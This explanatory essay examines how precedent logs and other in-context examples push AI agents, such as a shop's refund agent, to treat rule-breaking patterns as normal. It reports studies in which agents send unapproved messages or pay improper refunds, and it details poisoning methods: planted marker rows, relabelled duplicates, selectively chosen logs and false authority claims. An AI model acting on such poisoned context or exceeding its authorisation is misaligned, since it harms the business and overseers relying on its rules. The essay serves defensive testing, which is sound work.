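# When In-Context Examples Teach an AI Agent That Abusive Patterns Are Normal

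## How an agent learns from its context what is normal

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools. With access to a shop's payment system, for example, an agent can issue a refund, whereas a chatbot can only explain the refund policy. Companies already sell such agents. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a service from Amazon's cloud division whose agents verify an order, confirm that the wrong item arrived, generate a return address and issue the refund. They pass the case to a person only if the refund exceeds the company's limit or the case calls for human judgment.

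*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) lists six parts of such a system: the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy and procedure documents, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, which includes the customers. A change to any of them may change what the agent does. At each step, the model reads the text it has received and produced so far, then proposes a message or a tool call. If the builder has installed a gate, it can stop a proposed call before it runs. If nothing stops the call, it runs, its result is added to the text, and the next step begins.

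A model's context is everything it reads before it decides, including instructions, examples, logs, stored memories and its own earlier turns. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) treats a context as a sequence of items, each with an author and a level of authority. A refund agent's context might hold a rule from the finance department, a complaint from a customer and a line the agent wrote yesterday. Only the finance department has the authority to set a refund limit, but the model receives all three items as text and may not weigh them by who wrote them.

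In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its context, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe it as an accumulation of evidence. In one test, they swapped the labels on finance sentences marked positive, neutral or negative, so a model could answer correctly only by learning the new meanings from the examples in its context.

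A labelled example is a past case recorded with its decision or class. Each row of a refund log is one, because it pairs a request with an outcome, even if nobody meant the log as teaching material. A row can also act as a precedent, an earlier decision that the agent may apply to a new case.

### Anomaly detection and its two errors

Fraud teams used anomaly detection long before language models existed. An anomaly detection system builds a baseline of usual activity and flags whatever departs from it. A simple detector for refunds might store the average and spread of past amounts, then flag any refund that is far above the average relative to that spread. A more elaborate one would also compare the product, the time of day and the customer's history. An agent does something similar when it reads a log and judges whether a new request looks ordinary, but nobody has written down the formula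 it uses.

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a legitimate transaction and a false negative when it lets an abusive one through. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests in a week, 10 of them abusive, and its detector flags 58 requests, of which 8 are abusive. That makes 50 false positives and 2 false negatives. A stricter threshold might catch the other two abusive requests but delay refunds for a few hundred honest customers. The baseline, meaning the data that define what is usual, matters as much as the threshold. If abuse gets into those data, false negatives rise even at the same threshold.

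Even a perfect detector of unusual transactions could flag permitted ones and miss forbidden ones. A $900 refund for a broken sofa, signed by a manager, is rare but permitted. In a careless shop, $210 refunds may routinely go through without the required signature.

### A refund agent and its log

Suppose an online shop's agent has one firm rule, that any refund above $200 needs a manager's approval. For each request, the agent can look up the record, which holds the authoritative facts about that transaction, such as its amount and whether a manager approved it. The agent's context also holds the last twenty decisions. Eight of them appear below, and the other twelve are refunds under $200, all of which the shop paid.

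| Decision | Amount | Customer's reason | Manager's approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $38 | Wrong size | Below the limit | Paid |
| 7 | $215 | Arrived broken | None | Paid |
| 9 | $120 | Late delivery | Below the limit | Paid |
| 11 | $245 | Charged twice | Yes, for this order | Paid |
| 13 | $230 | Arrived broken | None | Paid |
| 16 | $210 | Never arrived | None | Paid |
| 18 | $64 | Changed mind | Below the limit | Paid |
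| 19 | $260 | Arrived broken | None | Paid |

Now a customer asks for $250 back on a lamp that arrived broken, and the record contains no approval. The agent should hold the request and ask a manager. But the request looks normal compared with the log. The amount is within the recent range, the reason is familiar, and four of the five refunds above $200 went out without approval. The log doesn't include the reason approval was missing. A clerk may have skipped the check on a busy day, the software may have had a fault, or someone may have been testing what the shop would pay.

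### Three bad inferences

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which concern what they approve of, a distinction that *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals* credits to Robert Cialdini and colleagues. The four rows in the log are evidence of a descriptive norm, while the $200 rule is an injunctive one. An agent can easily infer from the rows that what is frequent is allowed, because frequency is a decent guide to permission wherever people mostly keep to the rules. But a check for abuse has to establish whether people have kept to the rules, so the agent cannot assume it.

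People also tend to infer that common behaviour is acceptable. When Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told participants that a behaviour was common, the participants rated it as more approved and more moral. The effect was larger for matters of fairness and convention than for harmful acts, and skipping a signature seems much closer to a breach of convention than to a harm. In the nine experiments of *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, people judged even selfish acts as more moral and less deserving of punishment when those acts were common. These findings are about humans and do not show how a language model behaves.

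A model's sense of what is typical may also depend on more than how often something appears. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the weekly hours that 100 people spent on an invented hobby, with a grade beside each figure. GPT-4 came close to the true average when asked for it, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, it leaned towards the hours with better grades. If current models behave similarly, the word "Paid" beside a refund could work rather like a good grade.

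One remedy is to store how common a behavior is separately from whether people approve of it. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a system that does this, so it can record a behavior as both common and forbidden. In such a system, the refund log would be evidence only of how common a behavior is.

An agent may also wrongly infer that the four refunds were acceptable because nobody objected to them. That inference works only if somebody was looking and would have objected. The customers who got the money had no reason to object. The finance team may audit only once a quarter, and its complaints may sit in a system that the agent never reads. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a convention, which people copy because of the weight of precedent, from a norm, which rests on a pattern of sanctions.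 Twenty paid refunds could at most establish a convention. To learn the norm from conduct alone, the agent would need to see how people respond when a refund breaks it. Four refunds in the log broke the rule, but the log doesn't record what happened afterwards.

Sanctions can also be hard to interpret when they do occur. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer agent among agents that shared an unstated rule, such as using a certain symbol in every message. If the newcomer broke the rule, the others answered only "No response." Newcomers with only a memory of their last ten debates largely failed to learn the rule. Extra components for working out the rule helped, but newcomers that had them also copied harmless personal habits that no one enforced, even when this used up a tight word limit. The rules were deliberately arbitrary and the newcomer had to guess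 them, so a refund agent, which has its rule in writing, ought to have an easier task. Still, the experiment gives little reason to trust an agent to work out which patterns matter from others' behavior alone.

An agent could make a different mistake with decision 11, where a manager reviewed a single order and approved a $245 refund for that order alone. The agent might conclude that refunds of about that size are now allowed. If anything, the approval is evidence that the rule is still in force, since otherwise nobody would have needed to ask. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found agents applying a valid exception to a restricted case, with no attacker and no earlier error. Their tasks included a refund rule like this one.

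An agent can treat approval of one request as approval of another in the same message. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked an assistant agent to do an internal task, which the agent's user had authorised, and to message an outside contact, which the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in about a third, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated explicitly that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

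### Why the agent still needs its history

The agent needs the log as well as the rule, because refunds rise every January, when people send back their presents. Say the shop gets 40 requests on an ordinary day and 110 on a day in early January, many of them from people who did not place the order. Compared with the all-year average, January looks like organised fraud. A bad batch of lamps can also look like fraud, on a smaller scale, because it produces a run of near-identical claims that are all true. To avoid many false positives, the agent needs a baseline that fits this shop, these products and this season. Human managers need one too. The Amazon service that Wheatley described lets them ask why wrong-item returns have spiked over the past week, a question that makes sense only in comparison with earlier weeks.

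History can also make an agent more careful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 conversations, some of them about finance, in which a user gave an agent a limited job and somebody then asked for something outside it. The improper request came either immediately or after one to ten legitimate requests. With the legitimate requests first, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the improper request fell from 29.9% to 7.0%. For Gemini 3 Pro it fell from 32.2% to 24.2%, and for GPT-5.4 from 36.2% to 24.5%. All three still did more than 90% of the proper tasks. The earlier requests in this test were all within bounds, so the result doesn't show that a log like the shop's would make an agent more careful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also warn that somebody who shapes the early exchanges could use them to prepare a later abuse.

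The refund agent can therefore use its log to learn how many refunds to expect, for which products and for what reasons, but it should infer little else from it. There may well be more refunds above $200 in January, but each one still needs a manager's approval.

### Drift, poisoning and injected instructions

Drift is a gradual change in the baseline, whether or not anyone intends it. The January rise is drift, and so is a slow decline in how often staff ask for approval. Poisoning is deliberately placing or selecting data so that a system learns a baseline that suits the attacker. A group of fraudsters might obtain several refunds slightly above the limit so that a later claim looks routine. An insider can also poison the baseline using only true records, by picking which twenty decisions the agent sees and leaving out every refusal.

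The two categories overlap, since poisoning done slowly produces drift. The four unapproved refunds would look the same whether they came from tired clerks or a fraud ring, so the shop cannot tell which from the amounts. Provenance, which is information about where a stored example came from and who could have written it, may help.

Researchers who test an agent against poisoning usually report an attack success rate, the share of eligible test cases in which the manipulation leads the agent to make the decision the attacker wanted. Suppose the shop's agent correctly holds 100 unapproved requests when its log is clean. If it pays 30 of the same requests after someone alters the log, the attack success rate is 30%.

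Poisoned examples differ from injected instructions, a better-known threat in which an attacker hides an order in material that the agent reads, such as a line in a customer's message telling the agent to pay at once. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models injection as a choice in which the model, at any moment, obeys either one particular untrusted item in its context or none of them. Decision 7 in the log does not fit that description. It records that the shop paid $215, which could be entirely accurate, and it gives no order, so a filter that searches for commands would not catch it. Its influence comes from what it suggests about the next case, and it may add to the influence of decisions 13, 16 and 19.

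A false claim of fact falls somewhere between an order and an example. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the case of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and all that matters is whether the approval is real. They ran two of Meta's injection filters on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed some authority for the agent to act. They scored each filter by the probability that it would rate a random email with such a claim as more suspicious than a random email without one. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

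Training a model to resist injected orders did not help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim of authority. SecAlign, a version of the same model with that training, replied to 88.2%. Both models also replied to many of the neutral emails, so the failure came mostly from losing track of what the user had allowed, and only in small part from the false claim.

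Cutting the agent off from all outside text would block true claims as well as false ones. The shop's agent would hold back a $250 refund that a manager had approved by email an hour earlier, unless the approval was also in the record.

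## Estimating how many examples change a decision

Four refunds in the shop's log went out above $200 without approval. Whether four such examples would be enough to make an agent pay the $250 claim for the lamp depends on the model, its instructions and the rest of its context. Bigelow and colleagues have a formula for how the number of examples affects a model's behaviour. It fits their own experiments closely, and it gives anyone testing an agent a reason to try many more than four examples.

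### Examples as evidence

The formula treats in-context learning as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. The two hypotheses here are that the shop pays refunds above $200 without approval and that it holds them for approval. The model starts out giving one a higher probability, and each example shifts the balance towards the hypothesis that makes that example more likely. In the experiments, "belief" in a hypothesis is the probability that the model gives the answer that fits it, so the account doesn't require a model to have beliefs as people do.

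The arithmetic is easier with odds. A probability of 1.8% is odds of about 1 to 55. Suppose an unapproved payment is three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. By Bayes' rule, one such payment multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 55. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

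Bigelow and colleagues then make two assumptions about how evidence builds up. The first is that a hypothesis loses support in proportion to the number of examples that contradict it. In their experiments, every example fitted the target behaviour, so the target lost no support and its rival lost one unit per example. Under this assumption alone, the evidence for the target would grow linearly with the number of examples.

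They also assume that each further example adds less than the one before. This follows *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), whose authors prompted models with up to hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behaviour and found that the effect grew as a power law. Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example contribute A/n^α, where A is a constant and α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. Adding up N such contributions gives roughly A/(1−α) × N^(1−α). Writing γ (gamma) for A/(1−α) gives the formula:

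log-odds of the behaviour = b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, all of which show the behaviour. b is the log-odds of the behaviour with no examples, so it is negative for anything the model rarely does unprompted. γ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. If α is 0, every example counts equally. The probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

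The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The full model also has a term for activation steering, which means altering a language model's internal activations while it runs. That term is zero for an agent that only reads text. This section uses the paper's final model because an earlier equation in the paper has the signs reversed.

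### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Then N^(1−α) is the square root of N, and the crossover is at 4², or 16 examples.

| Unapproved payments in context | Log-odds | Probability of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The first four examples raise the log-odds by 2, and so do the next twelve. But the first four add only 10 percentage points to the probability, while the next twelve add 38, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability much further near 50% than near zero.

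A test with four examples would therefore miss most of the danger. At that level the agent pays 12% of the time, so a tester who tries ten requests has a 28% chance of seeing it hold all ten. Even an accurate estimate of 12% is a poor guide to how the agent will act after reading 36 such rows, when it pays 88% of the time.

The tester also cannot work out the crossover from the results at zero and four examples alone. Probabilities of 2% and 12% fit the formula with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, which puts the crossover at 16 examples. They also fit α = 0 and γ = 0.5 (crossover at 8) and α = 0.75 and γ = 1.41 (crossover at 64). The formula has three unknowns, so fitting it requires results from at least three different numbers of examples, and more to check whether the curve has the right shape.

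The starting point, b, is hard to measure for the behaviours that matter most. If an agent makes no improper payments in 100 trials without examples, its true rate could be as high as about 3%, or far lower. With γ and α as in the table, the crossover is at 16 examples if b = −4 and at 64 if b = −8. A tester has to keep adding examples until the agent fails some of the time, because results with no failures fit almost any curve.

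A written rule presumably makes b more negative, since the agent reads it before any examples. If so, a firmer rule would delay the crossover without removing it. Bigelow and colleagues did not test written rules, so this is a guess about how the formula would apply to them.

### How well the formula fits

Most of the evidence comes from persona tasks. The experimenters showed a model up to 128 examples answered in character, for instance as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and then asked whether it would make a given statement. Each of the five main personas had 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The in-character answer was "yes" for half of them, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

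On held-out data, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities, averaged across the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted the crossover points well, with correlations of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97, respectively.

These figures are weaker evidence for forecasting than they appear. The experimenters varied both the steering strength and the number of examples, but held out only steering strengths. The correlation of 0.98 therefore means that the fit carried over to a new steering strength, at numbers of examples already used in the fitting. It does not show that someone who has tested up to 16 examples can predict what happens at 64.

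The choice of tasks also favoured the formula. Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviours they expected a model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. For an agent with a firm rule, the probability of abusive behaviour might level off at 30%, however many bad precedents the agent reads. The formula cannot represent this because its probability always climbs towards 100%.

In harder tests, the correlation was 0.96 for finance sentences with swapped labels, though the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to show. The fit was as good for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, as for the small ones, but the larger model began to match a persona after only a few examples, so greater size was no protection. All four models date from 2024, so the parameters for a current model could be very different.

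### Labels that keep their usual meaning

Some researchers doubt that examples can overturn what a model learned in training, at least in small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples with inverted labels, such as a glowing film review labeled "NEG". Krishna Kumar concludes that a label's usual meaning acts as an anchor, and that a few examples can't make models this small adopt the opposite one.

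The main figure for this claim, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, would be zero for any model. An answer counts toward the rate only if it matches both the true label and the inverted one, which is impossible.

The accuracy figures are more useful. On one set of film reviews with two labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the inverted answer in 13% of cases after one example, 24% after two, 31% after four and 53% after eight. Some of those answers were ordinary mistakes, since the model was wrong about 10% of the time with no examples. Still, the rise is much like the curve in the worked example. With b = −2.8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives 14%, 20%, 31% and 51%. Four points are too few to test a formula with three adjustable numbers, but they give little sign of a fixed barrier.

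Other results in the same paper support the anchor better. Gemma-3-4B gave the inverted answer in only 18% of cases after eight examples. On a news task with four topics, where the examples shifted each label by one, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 76% to 44%, yet only 21% of its answers followed the new scheme. The remaining 35% matched neither the original labels nor the shifted ones. The examples had disrupted the old meanings without replacing them, which a clean switch between two hypotheses would not do.

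Eight examples may be too few, as the swapped finance labels did take effect with more. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested could learn flipped labels on some tasks, such as "hate" for comments that were not hateful, and that performance improved with more examples. Familiar meanings seem more likely to slow the learning of flipped labels than to prevent it.

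A builder shouldn't count on this anchor in any case, because "Paid" has its usual meaning in the shop's log. The four bad rows put a familiar label on cases that should not have received it, so the agent has no unfamiliar meaning to resist. Any protection must come from the written rule and the agent's training to follow rules.

### Inferring a rule or copying a pattern

A good fit to a Bayesian curve doesn't show that a model infers anything, because the model might be copying. Researchers have found parts of language models, called induction heads, that predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. An agent working this way would write "Paid" after a large refund because "Paid" came after the previous ones, without any hypothesis about the shop's policy.

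*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gives strong evidence that models copy labels from their examples. Liu gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label, then a test item that called for the other label. When the task was to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, accuracy fell to 12% or less in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced. When the labels were five nonsense words, four of the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer.

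Liu argues that this is hard to reconcile with Bayesian inference, because a mix of nonsense labels isn't evidence for any sensible rule. Liu also examined the internals of two models and found that the middle layers already encoded the correct answer, but later layers overrode it.

The order of the examples also mattered. One correcting example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last but had no effect when placed first. The formula doesn't include order, so it would give the same prediction for both placements.

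Liu tested base models, which complete text and have not been trained as assistants. When Liu put the examples into the chat format of an assistant model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the loss of accuracy shrank to 18 points. The pattern reversed in another assistant model. A refund agent is much closer to these two models than to a base model. The persona tasks are also evidence against pure copying, since a model that repeated the most common answer would have got only half of them right.

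The debate is most advanced on a toy problem. Experimenters arrange unrelated words on a hidden grid, show a model a random walk from word to neighbouring word, and ask it to continue the walk. Models learn to do this, and their internal representations come to resemble the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that copying is enough to do the task, because any word that followed another in the walk must be its neighbour. Disabling the induction heads, which do this copying, made performance substantially worse.

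In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two hidden layouts, a grid and a ring, and found that Llama-3.1-8B represented both separately. When they inserted activations from a run on one layout into a run on the other, the model favoured neighbours from the first layout. These included pairs of words that had never appeared together in the second run's text, so the model could not have copied them from that text. The effect on unseen pairs appeared only in later layers, however, and the researchers conclude that inference and copying work side by side. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also finds that models use context in two ways, one of which relies on a general form of induction head.

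Which rows a builder should count depends on whether the agent copies labels or infers a rule. All twenty decisions in the shop's log ended in "Paid", and an agent that copies labels would be swayed by all of them. An agent that infers a rule should ignore the fifteen refunds under $200 and the one that a manager approved, because they fit both hypotheses equally well. Only the other four, which were paid without approval, distinguish between them.

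*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) supports the first way of counting in a very clean setting. The paper trained small models on modular arithmetic and controlled how often an example distinguished the true rule from its rivals. With no distinguishing examples, the calculated evidence stayed at exactly zero, however long the context was. With some, errors fell quickly as the context grew.

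### Does the effect keep growing?

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used a different kind of test and found that fifty examples had no more effect than five. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals, after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The position of the lopsided verdicts in the conversation made no difference, which conflicts with Liu's result.

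The two sets of findings may be compatible. Temkit's earlier turns dealt with clear-cut items, so a run of refusals was evidence only that many bad items had come up, not that the standard had changed. In the persona tasks, each example was further evidence of a different standard. A log of unapproved payments resembles the persona tasks in this respect, so its effect could well keep growing. This is an argument by analogy, so the shop would need to test it on its own agent.

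Both the formula and Temkit's results suggest that examples most easily change the closest decisions. The shift was roughly twice as large, relative to its spread, on items where a model's verdict varied between trials.

### Mixed histories

The formula comes from experiments in which every example supported the same decision, but real logs contain both payments and refusals. Applying the formula to mixed logs is an inference, and there is more than one way to do it.

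The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues suggests subtracting the examples against the behaviour from those in favour and multiplying the result by γN^(−α), with N now the total number of examples. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used a different version for their mixed walks, in which the evidence for each layout depends only on the amount of text that came from it. They measured accuracy on the two layouts separately, so applying their version to a choice between paying and holding is a stretch. With the invented parameters from the worked example, the two versions can give very different answers:

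| Contents of the log | Way of counting | Probability of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 16 unapproved payments, 16 refusals | Payments minus refusals | 2% |
| 16 unapproved payments, 16 refusals | Payments counted on their own | 50% |
| The shop's twenty decisions | Only the four unapproved payments | 12% |
| The shop's twenty decisions | The four payments, diluted by the other sixteen rows | 4% |
| The shop's twenty decisions | Every row that ends in "Paid" | 62% |

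If the first row is right, a shop could cancel out a bad precedent by adding a refusal of a similar request, but if the second is right, refusals would have no effect. The last three rows describe the same log, yet their estimates range from 4% to 62%. Measuring γ and α more precisely would not show which estimate applies. A tester could learn more by keeping the number of unapproved payments fixed and adding harmless entries to the log, then refusals, while also varying their order.

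### What is known about refund decisions

No one appears to have fitted the formula to refunds, payments or fraud checks. In related work, *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) varied the number of past transactions a model saw before it classified a new one as fraudulent or not. It measured how well the model detected fraud, but did not estimate how many misleading examples would change the model's answer.

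The closest evidence comes from *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models a written policy, a refund or claim request and three similar past cases, then switched the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve". The requests were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved on some tries and denied on others. In one, a customer wanted a refund on a game after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. DeepSeek approved the refund in zero of six tries when the past cases were marked "deny" and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

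On paraphrases of nine real policies, the switch raised approvals by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On invented policies, it raised them by 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55 points to 38 in a paired test.

Every test used three past cases, so we cannot fit a curve showing how the effect changes with the number of cases. The results do agree with one feature of the formula, which is that the same rise in log-odds matters more for borderline requests. A rise of 2 takes a borderline request's chance of approval from 27% to 73%, but takes a request that the agent almost always refuses from 2% to only 12%. Yao and colleagues found no detectable effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied. However, those requests came with past cases modelled on a different request,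 and such cases had a weak effect even on close calls (9 points in the main comparison). The examples may have had no detectable effect because the requests were clear-cut or because the past cases resembled them less closely.

The formula leaves out how closely each example resembles the new request, unless γ can vary between examples. Because it only counts labels, it also leaves out the facts of the past cases. When the past cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. One explanation is that a weak request looks weaker beside strong ones.

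The shop's $250 lamp is a clear case under the $200 rule, so three or four bad precedents might barely affect a careful agent's decision. Thirty could still change it, and in some tests of agents a single precedent has been enough. To find how many precedents change its own agent's decision, the shop could take requests that the agent reliably holds and add 0, 4, 16, 36 and 64 unapproved payments to the log, with enough trials at each step to tell a 2% rate from a 12% rate. It could then fit the curve to the results for the smaller counts and check its prediction for the largest, a forecast that the persona experiments did not test.

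## Choosing the labelled examples

The shop's agent reads the last twenty decisions, but the shop could instead choose which past cases it sees. The shop would then have to decide how many cases to include, how many should end in each decision, what order to put them in, where to take them from and who should check the labels. Experiments on models that classify messages, transactions and log entries are relevant to each of these choices, although few of these experiments used current models.

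### Number, balance and order

Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, gave small language models labelled tweets and search-engine text, then asked whether a new item promoted something illicit, such as drugs or money laundering. On this yes-or-no task, most models improved until they had 16 to 32 examples, then levelled off. When they had to sort items into 13 categories, they were still improving at 128 examples. Deciding whether to pay or hold a refund is also a yes-or-no task, so a few dozen good examples are probably enough to teach it, regardless of how many bad ones would mislead the agent.

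Examples that resembled the new item worked better than random ones, especially when there were eight or fewer. The examples also needed labels. With 32 unlabelled examples, Mistral 7B did worse than with no examples, and its false positive rate was 42%, compared with 8% with 32 labelled ones.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two ways the example labels can bias the answer. Majority-label bias shifts it towards the label that appears most often, and recency bias shifts it towards the labels that come last.

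Liu's experiments with one-sided labels show that the first bias can set in abruptly. Qwen3-8B got 42% of the test items right when seven of its eight examples had the wrong animal's label, but none right when all eight did. When Liu used four animals and left one out of the examples, accuracy on that animal fell from at least 78% to 46% or less in all three models tested. The shop's log is also missing a label, since it contains no holds. Liu's effect was weaker or inconsistent in models trained as assistants, but adding a few holds takes almost no effort.

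The order of examples matters most in short lists. Wu and colleagues shuffled the same examples repeatedly and measured the change in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model catches most illicit items and most of its flags are correct. The standard deviation across orderings was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. But grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy even in lists of 32 or more. The model flagged many more innocent items when the illicit examples came last, and fewer when the benign ones did, at the risk of missing illicit items. A log in date order can accidentally group examples this way, for instance after a quiet week in which the shop paid every request.

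Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effects of reordering examples and replacing them. They tested 15 models on school-style questions, maths problems and topic labelling, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. On average, accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when a set was reordered and 2.3 when different examples were used. For GPT-5 nano, the newest model tested, order had the larger effect. About 250 extra labelled cases were enough to find an order close to the best one, but an order that worked well on one set of maths problems was no better than average on another. A shop would therefore have to test orders on its own requests.

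A two-point change in overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error increased, so it may matter more than its size suggests. For a refund agent, it matters a great deal whether the extra errors delay customers or result in improper payments.

### Three ways to tamper with the examples

Much of the best evidence on corrupted examples comes from tabular foundation models, which classify a new table row by using labelled rows in their context, without being trained on those rows. Like language models, they learn in context, but they can't read instructions.

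In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on detecting network intrusions. They used CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of benign and malicious network traffic, and N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, some of it produced by two families of malware. In each trial, a model received 2,000 labelled rows, half of them malicious, and then classified 1,000 others. The researchers ran every condition five times and averaged the results. They also removed duplicate rows, which made up 41% of N-BaIoT, and any column that could separate benign from malicious traffic almost perfectly by itself.

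They then altered the context in three ways. In the first, they relabelled some of the malicious rows as benign. In the second, they gave a few rows the same artificial marker, an extreme value in certain columns, and labelled those rows benign. They then added the marker to malicious test rows and measured the share that the model classified as benign, called the attack success rate. In the third, they filled part of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows that looked most like the opposite class, to try to blur the boundary between the two.

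These are the results for CIC-IDS2017:

| Change to the context | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of malicious rows relabelled benign | Overall accuracy | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 20% of malicious rows relabelled benign | Overall accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Ten marked rows labelled benign | Marked attacks passed as benign | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| 20% of the context chosen from genuine borderline rows | Overall accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% |

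Results on N-BaIoT were similar. Relabelling 20% of the malicious rows cut TabICL's accuracy to 86.9%. With ten marked rows, TabPFN-2.5 let through 100% of marked attacks and TabICL let through 99.7%. The drop in TabICL's accuracy varied widely between trials on both datasets, so the 88% figure averages some mild drops and some much worse ones.

The number of altered rows does not reliably predict the damage. Relabelling 5% of the malicious rows, about 50 in total, barely changed accuracy. The marker needed only ten rows, or 0.5% of the context. It worked in whichever columns the researchers put it, with a success rate of at least 91.7% on CIC-IDS2017.

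Selecting genuine rows did no systematic harm at any level up to 20%, even on the tenth of test rows closest to the opposite class. This should reassure the shop only a little, because Nassiri and colleagues tried only one way of selecting rows and kept the numbers of benign and malicious rows equal throughout. An insider who leaves every refusal out of the agent's examples changes that balance.

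### What overall accuracy leaves out

When 20% of the context rows carried a marker, both models let every marked attack through. Their accuracy on ordinary test rows was still 99.8% and 99.9%, because those rows don't carry the marker and so don't trigger the behaviour that the marked examples taught.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests, and five are abusive claims that share some feature with a few planted examples. If the agent wrongly pays all five, its accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, but the attack success rate is 100%. A test on past requests might contain no such claims and so show no drop in accuracy.

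The shop can't test for the marker because it doesn't know what the marker is. Spot checks are weak too. If ten rows in 2,000 are bad and somebody checks 100 at random, the chance of finding any of the ten is about 40%, and a single odd row may look like a typing error. But people can read every example in a set of sixteen or thirty-two.

An attacker may not need a marker. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, picked rows that a model classified correctly and added exact copies of them to the context with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, one copy reversed 53% of these predictions in TabICL and 65% in TabPFN, and three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the right label reversed almost none, so the wrong label caused the reversals, rather than the repetition. Accuracy on the other rows hardly changed.

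*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that a slightly older version, TabPFNv2, behaves as if it takes a vote among the context rows, giving most of the weight to the few it treats as most similar to the new row. A false label on a near-identical row would then count far more than one on a distant row. This may also be why scattered relabelling did so little in the intrusion tests, since each false row probably had many similar, correctly labelled rows around it. TabICLv2 compares a new row with the average of each class, which one extra row should barely move. Alparslan found that the false copy instead shifts TabICL's representation of the new row itself towards the wrong class.

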